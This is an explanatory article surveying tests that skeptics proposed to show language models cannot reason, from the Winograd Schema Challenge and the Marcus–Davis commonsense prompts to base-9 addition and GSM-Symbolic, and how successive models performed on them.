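# Tests proposed by language model skeptics and how models performed on them

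## What the skeptics claimed and how a test could settle it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, which it learns to do from a very large body of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2019, language models have answered questions and written essays and software well enough to pass for people. Throughout that time, some researchers, known here as language model skeptics, have argued that the models lack reasoning or understanding, or that this kind of system cannot acquire them. Many skeptics have named tasks that the models should fail if the skeptics are right, and a few have bet money on the outcome. Other people then ran the tasks on newer models.

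### Why prediction looked like pattern matching

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed a stretch of tokens to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text runs "the suitcase is too" and the next word is "small". If the network gave "small" a probability of p, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce −log p, which makes "small" more probable after those words. It repeats this for hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers don't give the network a definition of a suitcase or a rule about what fits in one.

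Training rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. Much text can be predicted from regularities alone, and a model can answer a question that people have answered online many times without working it out. Skeptics inferred that the models do pattern matching, meaning that they recombine regularities in the training data and cannot work out the answer to a new problem. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a well-known version of this argument in 2020, saying that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Before the present models existed, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that statistical language processing had succeeded on limited tasks, and that this success generally did not extend to deep reasoning.

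Critics of the skeptics have pointed out that this inference has a gap, because the goal of training does not determine the method a network ends up using. Doing a sum helps a network give a high probability to the correct answer when that sum appears nowhere in its training data. Training might produce methods like this, or simpler ones that work most of the time. We can find out which kind a particular network uses by giving it problems to solve.

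### Three claims in one sentence

When skeptics say "language models cannot reason," they may mean that current models fail some task. This failure claim is the easiest to check, since anyone with access to the models can run the task. It also goes out of date fastest, since it covers only the models that someone has tried.

It may instead mean that this kind of system can never do the task, whatever its size, which is the limit claim. Levesque and colleagues came close to making this claim when they called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of words could yield the right answers to one of their examples. A single fair pass refutes a limit claim, but even many failures support it only weakly, because the next model may differ. Whether a pass counts depends on what "this kind of system" covers. It may or may not include a program that writes ten pages of working before it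 answers, or one that uses a calculator for arithmetic, and this is hard to settle after the test if the skeptic didn't specify it beforehand.

The understanding claim is that even complete success would not amount to understanding. Its classic source is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so good that his written replies pass for a native speaker's. Searle argued that the understanding is still missing. No test score can refute this argument, because it already assumes that the behavior is right. Levesque and colleagues thought the argument was vacuous, because a system that behaved so well without understanding would very probably be too large to fit inside our universe. Even so, they defended only a weaker thesis about their own test, that anything that passes it is behaving in a way we would say shows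 thinking in people.

Some skeptics who claim that models lack understanding also make a testable prediction. If a model has the right answer without grasping why it is right, it should have trouble when someone rewords the question or asks for the reason.

Both skeptics and enthusiasts can go wrong by confusing the three claims. When a model passes a test that a skeptic's limit claim said it would fail, the skeptic can switch to the understanding claim without acknowledging that the limit claim was wrong. An enthusiast can treat the same pass as proof of understanding, though it refuted only a prediction of failure.

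### What stands behind a score

A test score means little unless we know what kind of model took the test. A base model answers directly, as GPT-3 did when OpenAI released it in 2020. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, has had further training to produce long intermediate working before it answers. The same product can now behave in either way, so a report that GPT-5 failed a test is incomplete without the setting used. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) put yes/no questions about order to GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and separately compared responses to identical prompts at several levels of effort. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that users of GPT-5.4 choose the level themselves.

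Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is common. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found signs of memorization in 72.5 percent of them on average across six models. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) also counts it as memorization when the training data contain only a similar sequence of words, not an exact copy.

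Targeted training uses many tasks that resemble the test but none of its questions. In *WinoGrande* (2019), for example, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues trained a model on thousands of pronoun puzzles before giving it a famous set of 273 others. People prepare for exams in the same way, and it isn't cheating. But the score may not show broader ability, since a system that has practiced one kind of puzzle may be good at nothing else.

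Finally, test results depend on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, what it may remember and which tools it has. The same model will do better at long multiplication if its harness includes a calculator, and that improvement isn't evidence about the model itself.

### How far a result should move an opinion

Bayes' rule puts these worries into numbers. Write A for "the system has the ability". After a pass, the probability of A is

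P(A | pass) = P(pass | A) × P(A) / [P(pass | A) × P(A) + P(pass | not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose an observer initially thinks a system has a 0.2 probability of having the ability. Systems with the ability sometimes make mistakes, so they pass the test 90 percent of the time, and systems without it pass 10 percent of the time by luck. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 have the ability and 180 of these pass, while 800 lack it and 80 of these pass. So 180 of the 260 systems that pass have the ability, and a pass raises the observer's probability to about 0.69.

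If the questions leak into the training data and unable systems pass 60 percent of the time, 480 unable systems pass along with the 180 able ones. A pass then raises the probability that a system is able only to about 0.27, so the observer learns almost nothing from the same score.

A failure can also be misleading. On the clean test, 20 able systems and 720 unable ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is able from 0.2 to about 0.03. But suppose the test requires answers in an awkward format, and because of the format only 40 percent of able systems pass. Then 120 able systems fail along with the 720 unable ones, and a failure lowers the probability only to about 0.14.

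| Test | Able systems pass | Unable systems pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Contaminated | 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Awkward format | 40% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Contamination makes passes unreliable evidence of ability, but failing a test still counts heavily against a model that may have seen the answers. When a test has an awkward format, the failures are unreliable instead, and a model that passes anyway deserves a good deal of credit.

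The starting probability also matters. A firm skeptic who starts at 0.01 and sees a pass on the clean test should move to about 0.08, so two people can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree. In practice, most disputes are about the third column, which gives how often a system without the ability would pass. Nobody can look up that rate, so the test's designers have to estimate it, and a celebrated test of the 2010s shows how wrong the estimate can be.

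### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought conversation left too much room for jokes and evasion, so he wanted questions with one right answer. He took the pattern from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In the best-known question, a trophy "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the machine has to say which of the two objects "it" refers to. The answer is obviously the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase.

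Pairing the sentences defeats any cue that ignores the changed word, such as word order or the distance between noun and pronoun, because the cue points to the same noun in both sentences and so must be wrong in one of them. The examiner uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a program that relies on such cues gets 50 percent. Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude cues in the changed word itself. They disallowed a sentence about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills are never pregnant. They also disallowed one about a racecar that passes a school bus because it is going so "fast", since racecars and speed appear together in print. The trophy and suitcase question is acceptable because either object can be big or small. They called such questions "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of English text would probably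 not help, provided that nobody had posted the answers on the Web. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense.

In the table's terms, they put the pass rate of systems that lack the ability close to zero. For some years this looked right. The only formal contest was held in 2016, and its first round had 60 pronoun problems taken from ordinary texts. The best of six entries scored 58 percent, and the organizers awarded no prize, according to NYU's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. People score in the low nineties on the schemas.

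Scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was supposed to require thinking, then rose from near chance to near human level in about three years. In May 2019, *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, a Google model that learns by guessing hidden words. BERT scored 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences after extra training on similar pronoun problems, and 61.9 percent without it. By November, Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90.1 percent with RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, after their own targeted training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 scored between 88.3 and 89.7 percent with no training on the task.

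The higher scores could mean that the models had acquired common sense or that the pass rate had been estimated wrongly. Part of the rise came from how researchers posed the question. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) kept the model fixed and varied only the set-up, for example whether it compared the two candidate nouns or judged one of them alone. RoBERTa's score ranged from 67 to 86 percent. The test had only 146 questions, so the exact scores are imprecise, but the spread is too wide to ignore. The result counts against the skeptics as much as for them, since some of the low early scores must have reflected an awkward format.

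Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for leftover cues by deleting both nouns from each sentence. This left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which no reader could resolve. RoBERTa, with the targeted training, still picked the right noun 60.7 percent of the time, so the remaining words did contain cues. When the researchers gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, the model's score dropped from 89.7 to 79.4 percent.

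That drop is less damning than it sounds. A model that errs on 10.3 percent of sentences and fails 20.6 percent of pairs must have made exactly one error in every failed pair, which means that it chose the same noun twice and the changed word did not affect its answer. It answered both sentences correctly in the remaining four-fifths of pairs, which it could not have done using the kind of cues that Levesque's design was meant to defeat. Stronger evidence against the models was that those without targeted training did no better than chance under the strict scoring. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the apparent common sense came mostly from practice on the puzzles.

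That explanation does not fit GPT-3, which had no such practice. GPT-3 may instead have seen the test questions in training. OpenAI's check flagged 45 percent of the schemas as overlapping with the training data, yet GPT-3 scored only 2.6 percent lower on the rest. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than the 45 percent suggests. A model can also train on a text without memorizing it well. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted test questions and other passages in the training data of their own models. For the same number of repetitions, the models memorized a passage less well when the rest of the data was larger.

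Memorization also doesn't seem to account for scores on WinoGrande, the bigger and harder collection that Sakaguchi and colleagues built to replace the original. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) found that memorization had very little effect on those scores. It also found that every model tested did worse on paraphrased sentences, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from 78 to 70 percent. A skeptic would predict this drop, but the paraphrases also moved the blank to the end of the sentence, which changed how the software computed the score. The models tested were also well behind the best available at the time.

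Two of the three researchers who introduced the challenge in 2012, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later sided with the skeptics in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Levesque, the third, was not a co-author. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accept in the 2022 paper that machines have beaten the test, and write that it was easy for people and easy to grade but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve a pronoun because people use it to do so, but a machine could learn enough linguistic patterns to manage without it.

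One may suspect the skeptics of moving the goalposts, because they raised their estimate of how often a system without the tested ability would pass only after systems had passed. If that is always allowed, no test can ever count against a skeptic. In their defense, the objection was on record before the results. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem without advancing understanding. The review also has evidence from outside the test. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for the choice, and language models of the time still gave many nonsensical answers to everyday questions.

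The second defense depends on those failures, which occurred in models from about 2020 to 2022. It supports the failure claim for that period but gives much less support to the limit claim. The outcome of the challenge is itself a reason to be wary of limit claims, since the people who posed it had thought it implausible that statistics would get this far.

In 2013 the researcher Charles Ortiz, among others, suggested that a program should have to explain its choice of noun, but the organizers declined because they saw no clear way to grade explanations. Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors now had no replacement ready for the test, and they doubted that any large set of short questions could do the job. They proposed longer tasks with free-form answers, or an examiner who probes the system interactively. They advised such an examiner to ask about concrete things, because they thought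 a model of the time was more likely to make an obvious mistake about a pot knocked off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious.

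## Single questions that early models got wrong

After the Winograd Schema Challenge, skeptics often relied on single questions. They wrote a question an adult could answer easily, gave it to the best model they could access, and published the wrong answer. Anyone could then ask the next model the same question, and people did so repeatedly between 2020 and 2023.

### What text alone can teach

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper on natural language understanding (NLU), defines form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Language models are trained on expressions without the intents, so the paper concludes that the models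 cannot learn which intent goes with which expression. The paper compares this to training a system on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does, and then asking it to run a program.

The better-known thought experiment in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that about similar messages. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't send anything useful.

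In December 2019 Bender and Koller put the bear question from their octopus thought experiment to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year. Their prompt began "Help! I'm being chased by a bear! All I have is these sticks" and asked what to do. GPT-2 answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also tried a story in which a man called Robinson cries out the same words and a survivalist starts to reply, and they printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. In another, Robinson should hold the sticks over his head, which will stop his heart. A third includes the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turns into a news report about a grizzly.

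The second prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's five continuations gave seven, six, no number, ten and five. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. This claim is testable, and there was already evidence against it when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, released that May, reported that with solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not simply looking up the answers.

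Bender and Koller chose arithmetic as an example because they thought it required interpreting language in an external world. Anyone who defends their argument by saying that adding numerals is just more manipulation of form would have to give up that example.

The bear question is harder to score because safety advice depends on the kind of bear, and the prompt doesn't name one. A critic reported that, in informal tests, later models gave the right advice once the question specified the bear. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes the scenarios as illustrative, not diagnostic, which is probably the fairest reading. Bender and Koller's main argument implies that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but not that it would fail any particular question. If a system passes a test, one can always say that the test was not sensitive enough.

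"Climbing towards NLU" argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Some translation software learns from separate texts in two languages, with no paired translations. The paper said that if this software became as accurate as software trained on pairs, that would seem to contradict its argument. But its next sentence suggested that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding.

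The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski disagreed with Bender and Koller about how far a system can generalize from text. Bender and Koller held that more text would not help the octopus, because people keep having new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many replies. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022), Sejnowski pointed out that language models train on far more text than they could store, so they have to form an internal representation that also covers sentences they have never seen. GPT-3's results on the sums support him on this point, at least for arithmetic.

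Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar claim about physical knowledge in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said that no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 users had posted exchanges in which GPT-4 gave the right answer. One fair pass is enough to refute the word "never", although a few posted exchanges can't establish how often a model is right. These passes may not have been fair, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and the interview had already made an explanation of the example public.

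There was little basis from the start for LeCun's premise that text can't teach a model that objects move with the table they sit on. People rarely state this fact, but they constantly write about spilled coffee and bumped tables, and a network that has learned it will predict those stories better.

### The Marcus and Davis prompts

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for prompts that would make GPT-3 fail. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 runs of about 80 prompts. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had it, ran the prompts for them. Most prompts are the opening of a brief story for GPT-3 to continue. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the prompts at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses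 the word with the highest probability.

In one story that Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 to continue, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." It failed all four runs of this prompt, two of them with a word missing. In another story, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. At temperature zero, GPT-3 proposed removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw and taking off the top half. At the other temperature setting, it said you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their MIT Technology Review article about the tests, featured the answer about sawing the door.

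They published every run, which makes that choice easier to defend. They also disclosed how they chose the prompts. They designed them to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and threw out every prompt that the game handled sensibly, without keeping a record. They called their own totals "essentially meaningless". The totals don't measure how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general. The results do support the narrower claim that it made mistakes no sensible adult would make, and that some were easy to find.

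In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reran 15 of the failures on a newer model, using nine prompts that Marcus had published against GPT-2 and six that he and Davis had published against GPT-3 (*My Bet*, Alexander 2022). One prompt put two trophies on a table and added another. GPT-2 had given the total as five, and the newer model gave it as three. Davis and Marcus objected to the sample and reran the full set of failures, apart from a few duplicates, reporting the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus 2022). Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a forum post titled *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* gave results for all 15 of Alexander's questions.

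| Prompts | Model and date | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80, in 157 runs | GPT-3, August 2020 | Marcus and Davis | 71 successes, 70 failures, 16 flawed |
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | Alexander | 5 to 7 right |
| 6 that GPT-3 had failed | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | Alexander | 4.5 right |
| 80, nearly the whole set | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), June 2022 | Davis and Marcus | 40 successes, 32 failures, 8 flawed |
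| The 15 that Alexander used | GPT-4, about March 2023 | *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* | 15 right |

Davis and Marcus were right about the sample, because retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. Some answers did get worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly said that if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 it said five. Some of the improvement could also be chance, because a model that picks words partly at random will pass some failed prompts on a second try. If every prompt had the 45 percent success rate of 2020, an unchanged model would get at least four out of six right about a quarter of the time. The failed prompts were presumably harder than average, so the real chance is lower, but six prompts is a very small sample.

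In the full rerun, the success rate rose from 45 to 50 percent, but with 80 prompts the margin from chance alone is about six points, so the newer model may have improved slightly or not at all. The skeptics also graded the answers themselves, and they graded strictly. In one story, a diner has soup but no spoon. GPT-3 suggested asking for a spoon or, failing that, a fork or a straw, and they failed the answer because it included the fork. Davis and Marcus also reported that the newer model was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, an improvement that the success rate doesn't measure.

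GPT-4's 15 out of 15 is a much larger improvement, though the test conditions helped. The tester first told GPT-4 to complete the prompts in 50 words or less, which made clear that it was answering questions and left it little room to ramble. The test also left out most of the 80 prompts. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists Davis's tests up to July 2025, but those after June 2022 cover mathematics, verse and images, so his last score for the commonsense set predates ChatGPT.

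### Questions that make no sense

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in *The Economist* in June 2022, listed nine questions that Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. It gave October 13, 2017, as the date when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought people were impressed by GPT-3 because they asked it questions whose answers were already in print.

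Within days, a user of the forum LessWrong called rictic told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions. rictic flipped a coin each time to choose between a nonsense question and a real one, and reported in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) that GPT-3 could reliably tell them apart. The post also pointed out that one of Hofstadter's questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, isn't complete nonsense, because a Sudanese refugee had nearly done it in 2015. Sejnowski got a similar result with two of Hofstadter's questions and concluded that the original answers reflected the interviewer more than GPT-3, which had gone along with the nonsense.

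The instruction makes the task much easier, however. A commenter on rictic's post explained why, using Bayes' rule. If nonsense makes up one question in 10,000 in ordinary text, and a model should be 80 percent sure before it objects, the odds of nonsense have to rise from 1:9,999 to 4:1. The wording must therefore be about 40,000 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. Once the model is told to expect nonsense, the starting probability may be more like one in three, and a factor of eight is enough. Crude cues, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence, could supply that much.

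Davis suspected that GPT-3 was using cues of this sort to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones. On June 19, 2022, Davis (2022) ran a version in which GPT-3 could also answer "I don't know". It replied "Yo be real" when he asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is a strange but meaningful question. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis judged from a very small sample that GPT-3 was better than chance but not reliable. In one of Sejnowski's own examples, GPT-3 classed "How tall is an ant?" as nonsense on the grounds that ants come in different sizes, which fits Davis's explanation better than Sejnowski's.

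So GPT-3 in mid-2022 could spot some nonsense, but only did so when told to. Its ability fell between what rictic claimed and what Hofstadter allowed. A later comment under rictic's post reports that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, handled all of Hofstadter's questions without the instruction. If so, the objection about starting odds no longer applies, though the evidence is one user's posted exchange. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* describes how he has since changed his view of this kind of system.

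### Whether OpenAI patched the answers

A published failure is a poor test of the next model if the developer has fixed that one answer. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith thought he had caught OpenAI doing this, as *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) recounts. In January he had asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and got four contradictory answers, including "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March he got two sensible answers advising against it. Other answers improved overnight. When he asked whether he should use random numbers to grade his students, GPT-3 answered on March 18 that there was no definitive answer and on March 19 that he should not.

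Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and he inferred that they were writing in better answers as he exposed the bad ones. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company hired people to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that he was wrong. The contractors had produced examples for a round of fine-tuning, which is additional training on selected material. Randomness probably explains the overnight changes. A reader who repeatedly asked Smith's question about whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat got both good and bad answers within minutes.

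A model could also get a question right because the question had ended up in its training data, without anyone intending it. Marcus raised this possibility in *What does it mean when an AI fails* and complained, fairly, that outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI kept the data secret. Alexander had tried to control for it by asking a similar question alongside each original, and he found no sign of cheating. One reader of the GPT-4 post tried a couple of reworded prompts and also got good answers.

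Another reader argued that copying would not help, because the pages that discuss the prompts mostly contain GPT-3's wrong answers. But Marcus and Davis often explained the mistake. For the dining table problem, they wrote that the natural solution is to tip the table on its side or take off the legs, and a model trained on their page could have learned that answer. The 15 correct answers are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at these questions, but weaker evidence about how it would do on unpublished ones.

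### What a corrected error shows

Alexander focused on a cycle he saw in these prompts. A company releases a model, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that these require true intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander argued that none of Marcus's examples was evidence for Marcus's view of intelligence, because newer models kept getting them right and he expected larger ones to continue doing so. He did not claim to have shown that the view itself was wrong.

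Marcus replied that he cared about the general problem, not particular strings of words. He granted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he and Davis could still easily find new failures in the same areas, including physical, biological and social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He took this to mean that the models had seen more text and matched patterns better but still lacked any model of how the world works. He also pointed out that a system is hard to trust if nobody can predict its mistakes, regardless of how much it understands.

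Part of Alexander's case holds regardless of size. In January 2020 Marcus had called GPT-2's failures "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". If failures are evidence for that conclusion, passes must be evidence against it. Suppose someone gives even odds that text prediction can never produce a model of the world. They expect an early system to fail a given question 90 percent of the time if that is true and 60 percent if it is false, since small early systems fail a lot either way. A failure raises their probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but a pass lowers it to 0.20. Marcus could answer that a system with no model of the world can pass such questions by training on more text, but then failing them was weaker evidence than he thought.

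The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, treated the prompts as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does. An airplane can outfly a bird without working like one, so later successes would not show that hypothesis to be true. This is a reasonable defense of the prompts, but it applies only to a claim about people, and Marcus was also predicting what machines would be unable to do.

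Alexander's explanation of the improvement is also incomplete. He called the 2022 model a bigger version of GPT-3, but OpenAI had described the fine-tuning that Smith misread, which used examples and rankings supplied by people. The reruns can't show how much of the gain came from size and how much from this training. They support the prediction that specific errors would soon disappear more strongly than the claim that scale would be the reason.

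New errors do little to support either Marcus's argument or Alexander's, because both men predicted them. Marcus offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. Failures did turn up. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems, most of them newly written to avoid contamination, and argued from its answers that it could not reason.

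Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. One child proves little, but if she has a model of the world, then having one must be compatible with giving some silly answers. Marcus wrote that he could retire if language models stopped being inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he never said how few errors would show that the weakness had gone. He also exempted systems combined with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old.

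Marcus's claim also requires the new errors to be of the same kind as the old ones, and by 2023 some of them were not. He complained that GPT-4 could not understand the word "third" after it made mistakes on questions about the third word or letter of a sentence. Readers of the GPT-4 post blamed the way the model receives text, as tokens rather than letters, and one noted that it could name the third digit of the third three-digit prime. Difficulty counting letters is a real weakness, but it has little to do with knowing whether grape juice is poisonous. To test whether the original weakness remained, someone would have had to write many new questions about drinks, furniture and flour, and keep even those the model answered correctly.

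## Familiar problems with the details changed

Writing new questions by hand is slow, so between 2023 and 2024 several groups tried to separate reasoning from recall by altering kinds of problems that models already solved. They kept the logic and changed the surface details or one of the rules. A person who understands addition can add any two numbers and, with some care, can do it in an unfamiliar number system. A system that has stored common sums and their usual steps should do well on ordinary sums and badly on unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore measured how much performance dropped on the altered problems.

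Changing only the names and numbers in a problem tests whether a model has memorized particular questions. Changing a rule is a harder test, because a model may have a method that works for any ordinary sum but fails when the rule is different. In both cases the inference depends on the changed version being no harder for someone who reasons, and most of the disputes below are about whether it is. Other researchers renamed the objects and actions in planning problems for the same purpose.

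### Addition in base 9

In base 9 the digits stop at 8, and a column of a sum carries when it reaches nine, rather than ten as in everyday base 10. To add 57 and 26 in base 9, the first step is 7 plus 6, which is thirteen, or one nine with four left over, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 carries. Then 5 plus 2 plus the carried 1 is 8, so the answer is 84. A model that ignores the instruction and adds in base 10 will wrongly answer 83.

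Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. The March 2023 version got every problem right in base 10 and 23.4 percent right in base 9. When they told it to think step by step, it scored 98.2 percent in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction to work in base 9, since it could name the number after a given one in that base 90 percent of the time.

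"Reasoning or Reciting?" calls such altered problems counterfactual tasks and tests 11 kinds. One used a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. On problems where this matters, GPT-4's first attempts worked 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent in ordinary Python. In another task, GPT-4 had to say whether a four-move chess opening was legal, where random guessing would score 50 percent. Its accuracy fell from 87.8 to 53.6 percent when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, although it could always say where the pieces stood. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.8 to 82.7 percent, on logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense.

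A system that had only memorized base-10 sums would have scored close to zero in base 9, because the researchers left out sums with the same answer in both bases. Wu and colleagues accordingly wrote that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. Their best evidence of reciting is the comparison between base 9 and base 8, which are about equally hard, although programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. Without step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8, nearly 60 points more than in base 9. Both bases require carrying at an unfamiliar point, so that difficulty can't explain the gap.

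However, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent when the prompt included 16 worked sums. Wu and colleagues stressed that the gains were leveling off and that a gap remained. But a model that needs only 16 examples to get most sums right must already have had most of the procedure, so the score of 23.4 percent partly reflects the prompt.

### School problems with an extra clause

GSM8K, a popular collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, had been public since 2021, so models could have been trained on the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study done mostly at Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. They also made versions with more conditions, and versions with an added clause that sounded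 relevant but didn't affect the answer.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The altered problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. He still has 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model (2024) | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
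|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. The second column of scores only weakly supports this. They write that every model did worse with new names and numbers, but GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point and o1-mini gained a little. The smaller models lost more. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected in 2025 that the statistical test treated the score on the 100 originals as exact, although that score is also subject to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since added a note accepting that the drops are not statistically significant under Ivanova's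 assumptions, which they don't share.

GSM-Symbolic argued that when conditions are added to a problem, accuracy falls faster than the number of steps rises, as one would expect from pattern matching. Phi-3-mini and Gemma fit that description. But o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, did as well with two extra conditions as with none. If a steep fall is a sign of pattern matching, this result should count against the paper's conclusion for at least that model.

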